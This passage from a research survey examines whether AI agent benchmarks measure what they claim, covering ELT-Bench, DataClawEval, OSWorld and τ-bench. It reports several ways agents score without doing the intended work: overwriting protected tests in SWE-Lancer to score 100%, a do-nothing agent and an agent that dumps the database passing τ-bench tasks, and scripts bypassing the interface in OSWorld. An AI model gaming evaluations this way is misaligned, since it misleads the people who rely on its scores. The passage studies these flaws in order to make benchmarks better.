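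3. They gave each folder to a separate instance of Claude Opus 4.5. For every mismatched column, the model tried different queries on the source data, looking for one that reproduced the reference answer in every row. It then reported how that query differed from the agent's. It found a match for 630 columns and flagged the other 30 as possible errors in the reference answers.
4. A data engineer reviewed the reports, assigned each column to a category of error, and attributed the error to either the agent or the benchmark.
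5. Three annotators independently classified a random sample of 50 columns. On whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. This statistic corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. For the exact category, out of 14, it was 0.755.

The annotators worked from the model's reports, so the kappa shows that people draw the same conclusion from a given diagnosis, but not that the diagnosis is right. The matching queries are better evidence because anyone can run them and compare the results.

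Still, a reference answer can be wrong even when a query reproduces it. One column should mark posts by "the most influential user" of an online forum. The reference marks the posts of two users who rank around 306th by reputation and leaves out the user who ranks first. The only query that reproduces it selects users with a reputation of exactly 995, a rule that appears nowhere in the task. The reviewers rightly blamed the benchmark, but they might not have noticed a wrong rule that looked more sensible.

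### What it found

The audit attributed 442 of the 660 mismatches to the agent and 218, or 33.0%, to the benchmark. The benchmark's faults were of three kinds:

- In 156 columns, the grader rejected an answer that was equivalent to the reference.
- In 32 columns, the description was ambiguous.
- In 30 columns, no reasonable query could produce the reference values.

A column of economic growth rates shows how the grader could reject a good answer. The task describes the column only as the growth rate of each country's gross national product (GNP). The agent divided the change in GNP by the old GNP, which gave 0.0441 for Aruba. The reference has 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. The two sets of values differ by a factor of exactly 100 for all 178 countries with a value, so the grader marked every one wrong, which alone was enough to fail the whole data model. In Messick's terms, this is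 construct-irrelevant variance, because the score depended on guessing a format that the task didn't specify.

Of the 81 failed tasks, 67 (82.7%) involved at least one benchmark fault. Fifty-five of those 67 also contained agent errors, leaving only 12 with benchmark faults alone.

Most of the agent's own errors were in SQL. Flawed logic caused 221 mismatches, and joins that dropped rows or added spurious ones caused another 157. Together, these two kinds of error, which a test of data transformation should catch, make up 86% of the agent's errors. Zanoli and colleagues give 57.3%, which is the share of all 660 mismatches. In one typical mistake, the agent looked for the film with the highest replacement cost and kept only one row when several films tied. In another, it searched for "USA" in a table that uses "United States".

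### The corrected suite

Zanoli and colleagues released the corrected suite as ELT-Bench-Verified. They changed the grader to accept equivalent formats, such as percentages and decimals, and to ignore row order where the task doesn't specify one. They also removed the 30 of 2,494 columns that had unreliable reference values.

They had considered replacing those values instead. To test whether they could, three data engineers wrote their own queries for the 30 columns without seeing the reference or the auditor's proposed fix. On average, any two of them agreed on only 57.8% of the columns, so there were no clearly correct values to substitute.

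On the corrected suite, SWE-Agent's SRDT rises from 22.66% to 32.51%, or from 46 data models to 66. Most of the gain comes from changing the grader, which adds 15 data models on its own. Removing only the bad columns adds 4, and doing both adds 20, so one data model needed both repairs.

The ReAct agent also rises to 66, from 41. Zanoli and colleagues call the tie a coincidence, since the two agents pass different sets of data models. But improving the grader and reference answers erased SWE-Agent's lead of five data models on the original suite, so the benchmark's faults had affected the comparison between agents as well as their absolute scores.

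The newer model accounts for 44 of the 64 additional data models and the benchmark corrections for the other 20, although the paper's title attributes the underestimation of agents to benchmark quality. The older model has no published score on the corrected suite, so we can't tell how much it would have gained from the same corrections.

Zanoli and colleagues kept the 32 ambiguous columns because they think agents should be able to handle unclear requirements. One column asks how many matches a football team won "in the 2010 season". The agent counted the season that ended in 2010, but the reference answer uses the one that began that year. A good data engineer would ask which season the analyst meant. ELT-Bench's standard task provides no analyst to ask and accepts only one reading, so keeping the column rewards a lucky guess more than skill at resolving ambiguity. It's also hard to see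 why the growth-rate column deserved a correction and this one didn't. Zanoli and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree about which columns to correct.

The audit has other limits. It covered only one agent's failures, and another agent might have exposed different faults. One person classified most of the columns. More importantly, auditing only failures will mostly turn up reasons to raise the score. If the agent made the same mistake as whoever wrote the reference answer, the column passed and nobody investigated it.

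In a separate check that partly addresses this, three engineers compared the agent's output with the reference in 50 columns, without knowing how the graders had marked them. They judged the output equivalent to the reference in all 15 of these columns that the original grader had passed, all 20 that only the new grader had passed, and 7 of the 15 that both had rejected. Fifteen rejected columns are too few to estimate how often the graders wrongly reject a column, but the result suggests that the corrected score may still be too low. It also fits poorly with the main audit, which attributed most of the remaining mismatches to the agent.

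### Errors in the text-to-SQL questions

Most of ELT-Bench's data models come from BIRD, which also has many annotation errors. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited 498 BIRD questions and found errors in 52.8% of them. They also found errors in 62.8% of the 121 questions with public answers in Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark with longer queries.

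Their method resembles the ELT-Benchmark audit, but it doesn't start from one agent's failures. A reviewing agent running on OpenAI's o3 tested each reference query against the database and wrote a report. Human experts then checked every question the agent had flagged, and used the patterns they found to look for errors it had missed. In one BIRD question, the user asks which special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column for "K-12" enrolment, which also includes kindergarten. The 52.8% covers ambiguous questions as well as plainly wrong answers like this one.

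To see whether the errors affected the results, the team corrected a random sample of 100 questions and ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and some agents moved as many as nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to first.

The corrections probably caused most of the reshuffling. With only 100 questions, agents with similar scores can easily swap places by chance, but the ranking on the uncorrected sample still had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set of 1,534 questions. The rank correlation between the uncorrected and corrected versions of the same 100 questions was only 0.32, which is too low to distinguish from zero with 16 agents.

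These error rates don't carry over directly to ELT-Bench, because the BIRD audit covered only part of that benchmark and ELT-Bench's developers checked and corrected the queries they borrowed. The later audit found unusable reference values in just 1.2% of ELT-Bench's columns, although it could find them only where SWE-Agent had failed. Wrong reference answers made little difference to scores when agents failed mostly because of a misplaced password, but they affect the rankings much more now that loading is nearly solved and agents usually reach the SQL stage.

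### DataClawEval and the missing extraction stage

A newer suite could correct the imbalance by testing extraction properly. Meng and colleagues present DataClawEval, a suite of 100 tasks, as an end-to-end benchmark for data engineering. Its five engines are PySpark, HiveSQL, MySQL, PrestoSQL/Trino and FlinkSQL. The team tested 16 models in the same agent framework, and the best, GPT 5.5, scored 74.9 out of 100.

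Each task started as a production program at Tencent. The original requests and data weren't available, so a language model inferred the program's purpose and generated suitable input tables. Experts then added deliberate mistakes to the original code and checked that the input data exposed them and that the grader deducted marks. This tests outcome validity directly and should catch some of the grader faults that ELT-Bench's developers missed.

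The tasks involve little extraction because the input tables are usually already in the engine. In one MySQL task, the agent is given five tables about computing services and has to forecast how many copies of each service to run. In a Presto task, it starts with a table of advertising logs and has to count records and users. Neither task requires the agent to get data out of another system.

The 20 FlinkSQL tasks come closest, because the agent has to define the source of a continuous stream. But in the one that Meng and colleagues describe in detail, Flink generates the orders and payments itself, at 1,000 rows per second. The agent has to handle late events and time windows, which ELT-Bench doesn't test, but it doesn't need credentials for an outside system or have to handle that system's failures. Other tasks with names such as "User Tag Sync ETL" and "News Exposure Data Full Migration"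 more likely move data between tables in the same engine than between systems, given how the rest of the tasks start.

A table in the DataClawEval paper compares its suite with eight others on seven features, but it omits ELT-Bench and does not include extraction as a feature. As Meng and colleagues say, five engines give broader coverage than one warehouse, but almost all of the added coverage is in transformation.

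The best score of 74.9 also can't be compared with ELT-Bench's 32.51%. DataClawEval gives partial credit, and in most tasks 30% of the score is for process, meaning whether the agent explored the data, avoided unnecessary attempts and checked its output. For Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 74.3, the paper's figures imply that 52.1 points came from results and 22.2 from process. Exploring and checking are good habits for a data engineer, but an agent that skips them loses marks even if its table is perfect.

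Scores also vary widely between engines, which the total does not show. GPT 5.5 leads overall and on MySQL, with 88.8, but it scores only 69.0 on FlinkSQL, where DeepSeek V4 Flash leads with 85.0. Each engine has its own tasks, so these gaps may reflect task difficulty as much as knowledge of the engine. Time limits also affect the scores. GLM 5.2 ranks eleventh with 68.8, but 22% of its runs hit the limit and scored zero. Its average on the remaining runs is 82.1, the highest of any model, although the runs that timed out may have been on harder tasks.

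Other recent suites also concentrate on the later stages. *DAComp* describes its engineering tasks as work on multi-stage SQL pipelines. Snowflake says the 103 tasks in data-eng-bench give the agent a dbt project already connected to a data warehouse. Snowflake sells data warehouses and reports that its own agent does best on the suite, so it has reason to define data engineering as work done inside a warehouse.

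The pattern also has a practical cause. A transformation task needs only some tables, an engine and a reference answer, all of which fit in an isolated container. Testing extraction in ELT-Bench required running several separate data sources and a loading tool, and connecting them to a commercial cloud warehouse. Because extraction takes more work to set up and ELT-Bench's version of it is now nearly saturated, developers have little incentive to add more extraction tasks unless they make them harder.

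## OSWorld: computer-use tasks that can be done without the graphical interface

Unlike ELT-Bench, which omits some of the work its name implies, OSWorld includes the expected work but often lets agents avoid it. OSWorld tests computer use, which usually suggests operating a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that people control with a mouse. In many of its tasks, however, an agent can type commands or run a script instead, for the same credit.

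### How a task runs and what counts as a pass

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each attempt. The tasks use Chrome, LibreOffice, an image editor, a media player, an email program, a code editor and the system's own tools, including the terminal, where users type commands. Eight tasks need Google Drive and often fail to start, so the official OSWorld website lets testers leave them out, and most evaluations use the remaining 361.

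A task usually begins in the middle of some work, for instance with a spreadsheet already open. The agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, and in some set-ups also the accessibility tree, a text description of the items on the screen. It replies with a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at given coordinates, and then sees the result. When it stops, one of 134 grading scripts checks only the final state of the machine, such as a saved file or the browser's cookies, and not the steps the agent took. Thirty of the original tasks are impossible, and an agent passes those by saying so.

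Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best agent that Xie and colleagues tested completed 12.24%. That agent, GPT-4, used the accessibility tree without screenshots, while the best agent with only screenshots completed 5.80%. So even the first top score was not evidence that an agent could read a screen by sight. GPT-4o, given both kinds of input, completed 41.67% of the operating-system tasks, which rely more on typed commands, and 6.16% of the office tasks, although people did about equally well on both.

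### Epoch AI's review of the tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later examined the 361 tasks. One author sorted them by whether a terminal was enough to complete the task, whether scripts could replace much of the clicking, and whether the task had a serious error. A second author checked a random sample, and the published percentages are based on how often the two agreed. They judged what agents could do by reading the tasks, so the figures are informed estimates.

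About 15% of tasks need only a terminal. Some of these instructions ask for one, for example to force a frozen program to quit. Others leave the choice open, such as installing a code editor extension, which an agent can do through menus or with a single command. In another 30% of tasks, mostly ones that a person would do by clicking, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the graphical work. The GUI is hard to avoid in the remaining 55% or so.

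The review also found that interpreting the instruction was often the hardest part of a task. One instruction asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on some slides the box belongs to a group, which adds another choice. One reviewer thought the task hopelessly ambiguous, and the other guessed the intended answer. Epoch AI suggests that at most 28% of tasks are ambiguous, because people passed 72%. But people can pass an ambiguous task by guessing correctly, so the share could be higher.

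About 10% of tasks have serious errors, which can raise or lower scores. The instructions for a car-rental task include only the dates, but its grader also requires a pickup time of noon. In another task, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, and the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

The tasks have also changed over time. In July 2025 the OSWorld team released OSWorld-Verified, which revised most of the instructions and graders. By the time of Epoch AI's review, the team had changed another 10% of the instructions. Agents can score higher on a later version just because someone repaired a broken task. About 10% of tasks also depend on live websites, which may change without anyone editing the benchmark.

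### One spreadsheet task, done two ways

In one task, LibreOffice Calc is open and the agent has to fill every blank cell in the block B1:E30 with the value from the cell above it. An agent that works through the GUI might do the following:

1. Find the first blank cell in the screenshot.
2. Click the cell above it and copy the value.
3. Select the blank cell, or several in a row, and paste.
4. Repeat this for every gap in the four columns, scrolling as needed, and save the file.

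Each step depends on accurate clicking. If the agent clicks one row too high, it copies the wrong value.

An agent that prefers code can take a shorter route:

1. Read the name of the open file from the screen.
2. Open a terminal and write a few lines of Python with openpyxl, a package that edits spreadsheet files.
3. Have the script go through rows 2 to 30 from top to bottom, copying the value above into any empty cell in columns B to E.
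4. Reload the file in Calc. Before grading some tasks, OSWorld saves the file from the application's window, and an old copy left open there could overwrite the script's changes.

An agent that edits a spreadsheet by clicking cells and one that edits it with a script can produce the same file, and the grader cannot distinguish the two results. The agent that uses a script needs the screen only to learn which file to edit. Its passing score shows that it can write a loop but gives almost no evidence of whether it can find and click a cell.

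### Removing or replacing the named ability

This comparison also works for other suites. A tester removes the ability the suite is named for, or gives the agent a substitute for it, and measures how much of the score remains on the same tasks with the same graders. If agents still pass, those tasks don't require the ability, so they fail the "only if" half of task validity. The most extreme version uses a null agent, which does nothing. The remaining score doesn't show whether a particular agent used the ability when it was available, so the tester needs a record of the agent's actions to find out.

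If agents score lower without the graphical interface (GUI), they may have needed it, or the substitute may have been poor. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave agents 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Some agents could use only the screen, and others only a command-line interface (CLI) with a set of ready-made skills. The best GUI agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best CLI agent 48.2%. When the researchers added more skills, the CLI score rose to 69.3%. They used the graders to guide those additions, so comparing this score with the GUI score is unfair, but it does show that agents could complete more than two-thirds of these tasks without the GUI.

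The choice of tasks matters just as much. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that every command-line agent beat every GUI agent on 45 smartphone tasks chosen to favour the command line. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares the two kinds of agent on 343 desktop tasks that suit both, and the GUI agents passed more of them. To get this set, the researchers first had to remove whole applications that an agent can't sensibly operate from a terminal.

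Agents can score well without the GUI even on a suite built to require it. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 160 tasks that were supposed to need both clicking and commands. GPT-5.5 got the highest score, 0.768 out of 1, and every action in its records was a command. Shi and colleagues attribute its lost marks to the visual demands of the tasks, which may be right, but no agent scored higher by using both interfaces.

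### How much the other route matters for current agents

The OSWorld team runs many agents itself and records whether each could use "coding actions", a direct way to run code. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces these results up to 7 August 2026. The best agent with coding actions, from the company Intelligence Indeed, scored 90.2% on 25 July. The best without them, Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0% on 1 August. The gap is about 15 tasks, and each score comes from a single run. If a tenth of the tasks still have serious errors, both agents may also be close to the highest score the suite can meaningfully distinguish.

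These two agents differ in much more than coding. Several models appear on the leaderboard both with and without coding actions, which allows a closer comparison. All runs below had a 100-step limit, and the names in brackets are agent frameworks.

| Model | Without coding actions | With coding actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% (model alone) | 81.5% (Pointer) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.1% (UiPath) | 66.0% (Agent S3), 74.5% (HIPPO), 76.3% (VLAA-GUI) |
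| o3 | 23.0% (model alone), 51.0% (Jedi-7B), 56.0% (Agent S2.5) | 53.1% (GTA1) |

Sonnet 4.6 gained 9.4 points in a framework with coding actions, but the framework may have helped in other ways. A framework without coding actions raised o3's score by 33 points, and Opus 4.5's scores differed by 10 points across the three frameworks that allowed coding. The leaderboard scores therefore don't isolate the effect of coding.

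Shi and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, giving each model the same 244 OSWorld tasks with and without a command-line tool. With the tool, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 66.8% to 68.0%, Seed2.1 Pro's from 55.7% to 59.0%, and Kimi K2.5's from 53.7% to 54.5%. A small model they trained to mix clicks and commands improved far more, from 23.4% to 40.2%. The 244 tasks leave out the operating-system category, where a terminal should help most, so the gains on the full suite could be larger. For strong models, the tool seems to reduce the number of steps more than it raises the pass rate. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solved both ways, it needed about a third fewer steps with the tool.

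Neither comparison fully rules out the use of code, because an agent without a coding tool can still open a terminal window with the keyboard and type commands into it. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 doing this to install openpyxl for a task that involved collecting contact details in a spreadsheet. A "no" in the coding column means that the agent had no special tool for running code, but it may still have run code through a terminal.

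Epoch AI thought 45% of the tasks could be done mostly or entirely with commands. Even if Claude Fable 5 passed all of these, the other 41 points of its 86.0% score must have come from the remaining 55%. If 8 of those points came from correctly reporting impossible tasks, 33 would still be left. The best score in the original paper, 12.24%, could have come entirely from tasks that hardly need the GUI. Today's scores are too high for that, unless agents have found scripted solutions that the reviewers missed, as GPT-5.5 may have done on the tasks that Shi and colleagues built.

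Current agents can probably operate graphical software fairly well, but that doesn't mean they use the graphical interface when they have an alternative. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (MAI-UI Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes an agent that scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The agent can both click and run commands, and these were the two kinds of action it used most in computer-use tasks.

### When a script counts as computer use

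Someone who fills hundreds of blank cells with a short script is using a computer well, arguably better than someone who clicks on each one. It's also faster. In *OpenComputer*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds per task with commands and 622 seconds with the GUI. An operating system includes a terminal, and Xie and colleagues describe OSWorld's tasks as covering both graphical and command-line work, so they didn't present it as a test of only clicking.

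This is a good defence of the claim that an agent can get routine work done on a Linux machine where it is free to run commands, but not of the claim that it can operate graphical software. A hospital might want an agent to enter data in an old booking program that has no scripting interface, on a computer where staff can't open a terminal. A pass earned with openpyxl is irrelevant there, and two agents with the same OSWorld score could perform very differently. Developers who cite OSWorld as evidence of "computer use" can rely on the defence, but those who cite it for "GUI control" need to show whether their agent used the graphical interface.

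### What OSWorld 2.0 changed

In June 2026 the OSWorld team released a much harder suite, *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the reimbursement rules, match receipts in an email account to bank charges, find missing personal details in an earlier claim, and respond to a message that arrives while it is working.

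The new suite fixes several of the faults that Epoch AI found. It replaces live websites with 31 copies that the team controls. Some tasks include a simulated user whom the agent can ask about an unclear request. Each correction goes into a new numbered release, which keeps old and new scores separate. The grader checks an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints per task instead of giving a single pass or fail. The results include a partial score and the share of tasks completed in full, and Epoch AI uses the second measure in its chart.

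In the June paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists newer partial scores up to 3 September: 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.6% for Claude Opus 5. Yutori, which has its own agent on the list, combined official results with ones from other sources. The newer models have clearly improved, but the leaderboard doesn't give their full-completion rates.

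Yuan and colleagues call GUI-based operation "the central object of evaluation" in the new suite, but the agents they tested often worked in other ways. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, software interfaces and direct file changes, while Claude Opus 4.7 devoted roughly 37% to those methods and roughly 37% to the GUI. These shares come from one run per model, which GPT-5.5 itself classified and people then checked. The team also judged that agents had bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs by the two models, for example by force-closing a program or calling a website's hidden interface. Most of Opus 4.7's cases were changes to system settings, so the figure isn't a count of tasks solved by script.

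Some of the new tasks make the GUI hard to avoid or penalise a careless shortcut. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving, so an agent that acts on a screenshot clicks where the close button used to be. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. But an agent can complete another task by either clicking or direct editing, and the grader still checks only the final state.

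OSWorld 2.0 fits the name "computer use" better than the original does, because its tasks are closer to whole pieces of office and technical work, but it is not yet a clean test of GUI operation. The most useful part of the paper for making it one is an analysis of whether agents encountered each of ten kinds of difficulty, such as a changing screen or conflicting information. Yuan and colleagues label a run "untested" for a difficulty if the agent never reached it or took a shortcut around it. Using the same label for runs that didn't require the GUI would keep them from being counted as evidence of whether an agent can operate it.

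## τ-bench: customer service tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing

τ-bench (Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark) is a suite of simulated customer service conversations, and one developer presented its results as "agentic tool use". An agent can pass more than a third of its airline tasks without doing any work, whereas an OSWorld agent that avoids the graphical interface still has to get the work done some other way.

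### How a conversation becomes a score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent gets a written company policy and tools, 15 for retail and 13 for the airline, for actions such as looking up or cancelling a reservation. A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. The airline's database contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent can read or change it only through the tools.

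In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. When the conversation ends, the grader calculates:

reward = (database correct) × (required information given)

Each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database exactly matches the only correct outcome, which here is a return of the bottle and no other change. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required text, here "54.04" and "41.64". If a task has no required text, the second factor is always 1.

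This rule is fast and needs no human judge, but it doesn't check compliance with the whole policy. For instance, the agent must get the customer's explicit consent before changing anything, but the grader doesn't check whether it did. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn the reward without handling the conversation properly.

The τ-bench paper also tests how much agents rely on the policy by removing it. GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where the rules are close to common sense. The retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow written rules, which is one of the abilities the suite is meant to test.

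### A refund request that a null agent passes

Zhu and colleagues ran a null agent on τ-bench, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models in the original paper on the airline tasks, scored 35.2% on them.

One of the tasks that the null agent passes is a request to cancel a flight and refund the ticket. Suppose that the customer bought an economy ticket three days ago without insurance, and the flight is still going ahead. The policy allows her to cancel only within 24 hours of booking, if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if she has insurance that covers her reason. A competent agent would do the following:

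1. Ask for her customer ID, the reservation number and the reason for cancelling.
2. Look up the reservation to find the cabin class, the booking time and any insurance.
3. Compare these with the policy and conclude that she can't cancel.
4. Refuse the request and explain why.

The cancellation tool doesn't enforce the policy, so an agent that skips the third step could cancel the ticket and fail the task. The null agent skips all four steps and passes. It leaves the database in the same state as the competent agent does, and the task has no required text, so both score 1 × 1 = 1. An agent that refused for an invented reason would also pass, as would one that transferred every customer to a human, because the transfer tool doesn't change the database.

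A real customer would notice the difference between an agent that correctly refuses a request and one that does nothing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customers and then fill in a survey. One survey answer covered cases in which the policy ruled out the request and the agent correctly told them so, a category that τ-bench's grader lacks.

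The refusal tasks can still detect an agent that is too willing to act. Without the policy, GPT-4o passed only about 5 of the 50 airline tasks, so it must have failed at least 13 of the 19 that a null agent passes, presumably by granting requests it should have refused. But the tasks can't distinguish an agent that correctly refuses from one that can't do the job.

### How the null score changes the meaning of a result

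Suppose that an agent scores 60% on the airline tasks, or 30 out of 50. If it passed all 19 of the tasks that a null agent passes, it completed only 11 of the 31 that require a change or a specific answer. But it could also have completed 30 of those 31 and failed every refusal. The same calculation gives a range for any score:

| Airline score | Tasks passed, of 50 | Lowest possible score on the other 31 tasks | Highest possible score on the other 31 tasks |
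|---|---|---|---|
| 35.2% (GPT-4o in 2024) | 17.6 on average | 0% | 57% |
| 60% | 30 | 35% | 97% |
| 90% | 45 | 84% | 100% |

The null score makes low and middling results hard to interpret, but it matters much less for an agent that passes nearly everything.

A common correction for a baseline is to subtract it and rescale the rest. For the 60% agent this gives (0.60 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 35%, the bottom of the range. For GPT-4o it gives about −5%, which is impossible for a success rate. The formula assumes that every agent passes the 19 tasks automatically, but an agent that makes forbidden changes can fail them. Separate scores for the 19 tasks and the other 31 would be better, and anyone with the task-by-task results can calculate them.

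Repeating the tasks doesn't expose the null agent either. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure consistency. It is the chance that an agent passes the same task in all k attempts. GPT-4o's retail score falls from about 61% for one attempt to under 25% for eight. A null agent does the same thing every time, so its score on the airline tasks is 38% for any k.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that sends the customer all the data in the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the grader checks only that the required text appears somewhere in the agent's messages.

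### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

These tests were part of a wider review, for which Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They based it on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, faults that other researchers had reported, and their own experience of building benchmarks. It has three parts:

- **Task validity** has ten checks for shortcuts and impossible tasks, such as whether the agent can reach the correct answers and whether the environment stays the same over time.
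- **Outcome validity** has different checks for different kinds of grader. For text matching, one check is whether an agent can pass by listing every possible answer.
- **Reporting** has 13 checks, including whether the developers publish their code, give measures of statistical uncertainty and report the score of a trivial agent.

The team applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks. They gave each benchmark one point for every check it met, and ran experiments to measure the effects of the flaws they found. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

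Some of the flaws were severe. SWE-Lancer, a suite of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

However, a benchmark counts towards the "seven out of ten" if it fails even one check, no matter how minor. MLE-bench, a suite of machine-learning competitions, is among the seven with task validity flaws only because its prompt doesn't specify the versions of tools such as Python. The totals show that flaws are common, but not how much they distort scores.

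τ-bench isn't among those seven. The checklist's detailed scorecard gives it full marks for task validity and lists the null agent's success under outcome validity, although the paper's introduction uses it as an example of poor task validity. Both labels are defensible. If the task is only to leave the database in the right state, the null agent completes it without the ability the task is meant to test. If the task is to deal with the customer's request, the null agent fails and the grader is wrong to pass it. The second reading fits customer service better, and it points to a remedy, which is to check what the agent told the customer.

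A null test takes little effort, but only one of the ten benchmarks, the general-assistant suite GAIA, came with a result that Zhu and colleagues accepted as a trivial baseline. They recommend the checklist for benchmarks still in development, and used it to revise CVE-Bench, a suite of attacks on websites. Its original grader counted one kind of attack as successful whenever the command "SLEEP" appeared in a database log, even if the command never ran. This error inflated the agents' results by 32.5 percentage points.

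The checklist is much weaker at testing whether a benchmark measures the capability it is named for. One check is whether the developers clearly state how the ability they want to evaluate relates to what they measure. All ten benchmarks passed it, but a clear statement isn't evidence that the tasks cover the ability.

### Later versions

A successor, τ²-bench, appeared in 2025. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper about training agents to talk to users, says it adds a telecoms domain in which the customer also has tools, as in a technical support call. An agent that does nothing should be less likely to pass a troubleshooting task, because something is broken at the start. *Measurement Without Validity* says τ²-bench fixes quality problems and tightens the automated grading, but notes that its developers didn't compare the grader with human judgments.

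The newer suite, τ²-bench, is also slightly broader. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) counts 38 tools in three domains for τ²-bench, compared with 28 in two for τ-bench. Even 38 customer service tools are a small sample of "agentic tool use". The paper's own suite has 173 tools in ten domains, with customers who show emotions.

Researchers still used the original τ-bench in 2026, so reports should state which version a score comes from. An airline score from any version is also easier to interpret beside the null agent's score on the same version.

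### When the customer is a language model too

The simulated customer also affects whether an agent passes. A customer who volunteers every detail saves the agent from asking, and one who forgets part of the request can make a good agent fail. In one conversation Yao and colleagues describe, the simulated customer accepted the agent's recommendation of a lamp without checking the lamp's features. They argue that real customers make mistakes too and that agents should be able to cope. That defence is reasonable if simulated customers make roughly the same mistakes as real ones.

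Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether an agent's score on the retail tasks depends on which model plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and had four models play the customer in all 115 tasks, with three runs each. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two teams could therefore test the same agent and report scores almost 9 points apart. Some of the difference may be chance, since scores varied by about 3 points between runs with either Claude model. Seshadri and colleagues also couldn't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at playing a customer or had seen the tasks in training.

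Next, they replaced the simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had passed in all five. Each participant did four. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The fair comparison is with 50%, the average simulated success rate across the six levels, not with the 67% to 76% from the full set of tasks.

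The differences at individual levels were larger. On tasks the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks it had passed in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The average gap across all levels was 15.1 points. Task selection probably explains part of this gap. An agent that can pass a task a third of the time will still fail five runs in a row about 13% of the time, so some of the consistent failures were probably due to chance.

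That can't explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups drew on the same 18 tasks:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
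| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so differences other than dialect may also have contributed. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

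Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones. Part of the score therefore reflects how well the simulator plays the customer, which is construct-irrelevant variance unless the suite is meant to test how agents cope with unreliable customers.

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on all 165 tasks. They found that simulated customers make the tasks easier because they are too cooperative, give too much information at once and rarely object when the agent makes a mistake. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for how closely its communication style matched that of people, while separate groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with each other. Despite this difference in style, the agent's success rate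 was similar with GPT-4o and with people as the customer, differing by 9.6 points on average across difficulty levels, compared with 8.1 between groups of people.

### Can fractions of validity be multiplied?

In *Measurement Without Validity*, published in August 2026, William Caban combines problems with tasks, simulators and graders into one formula:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

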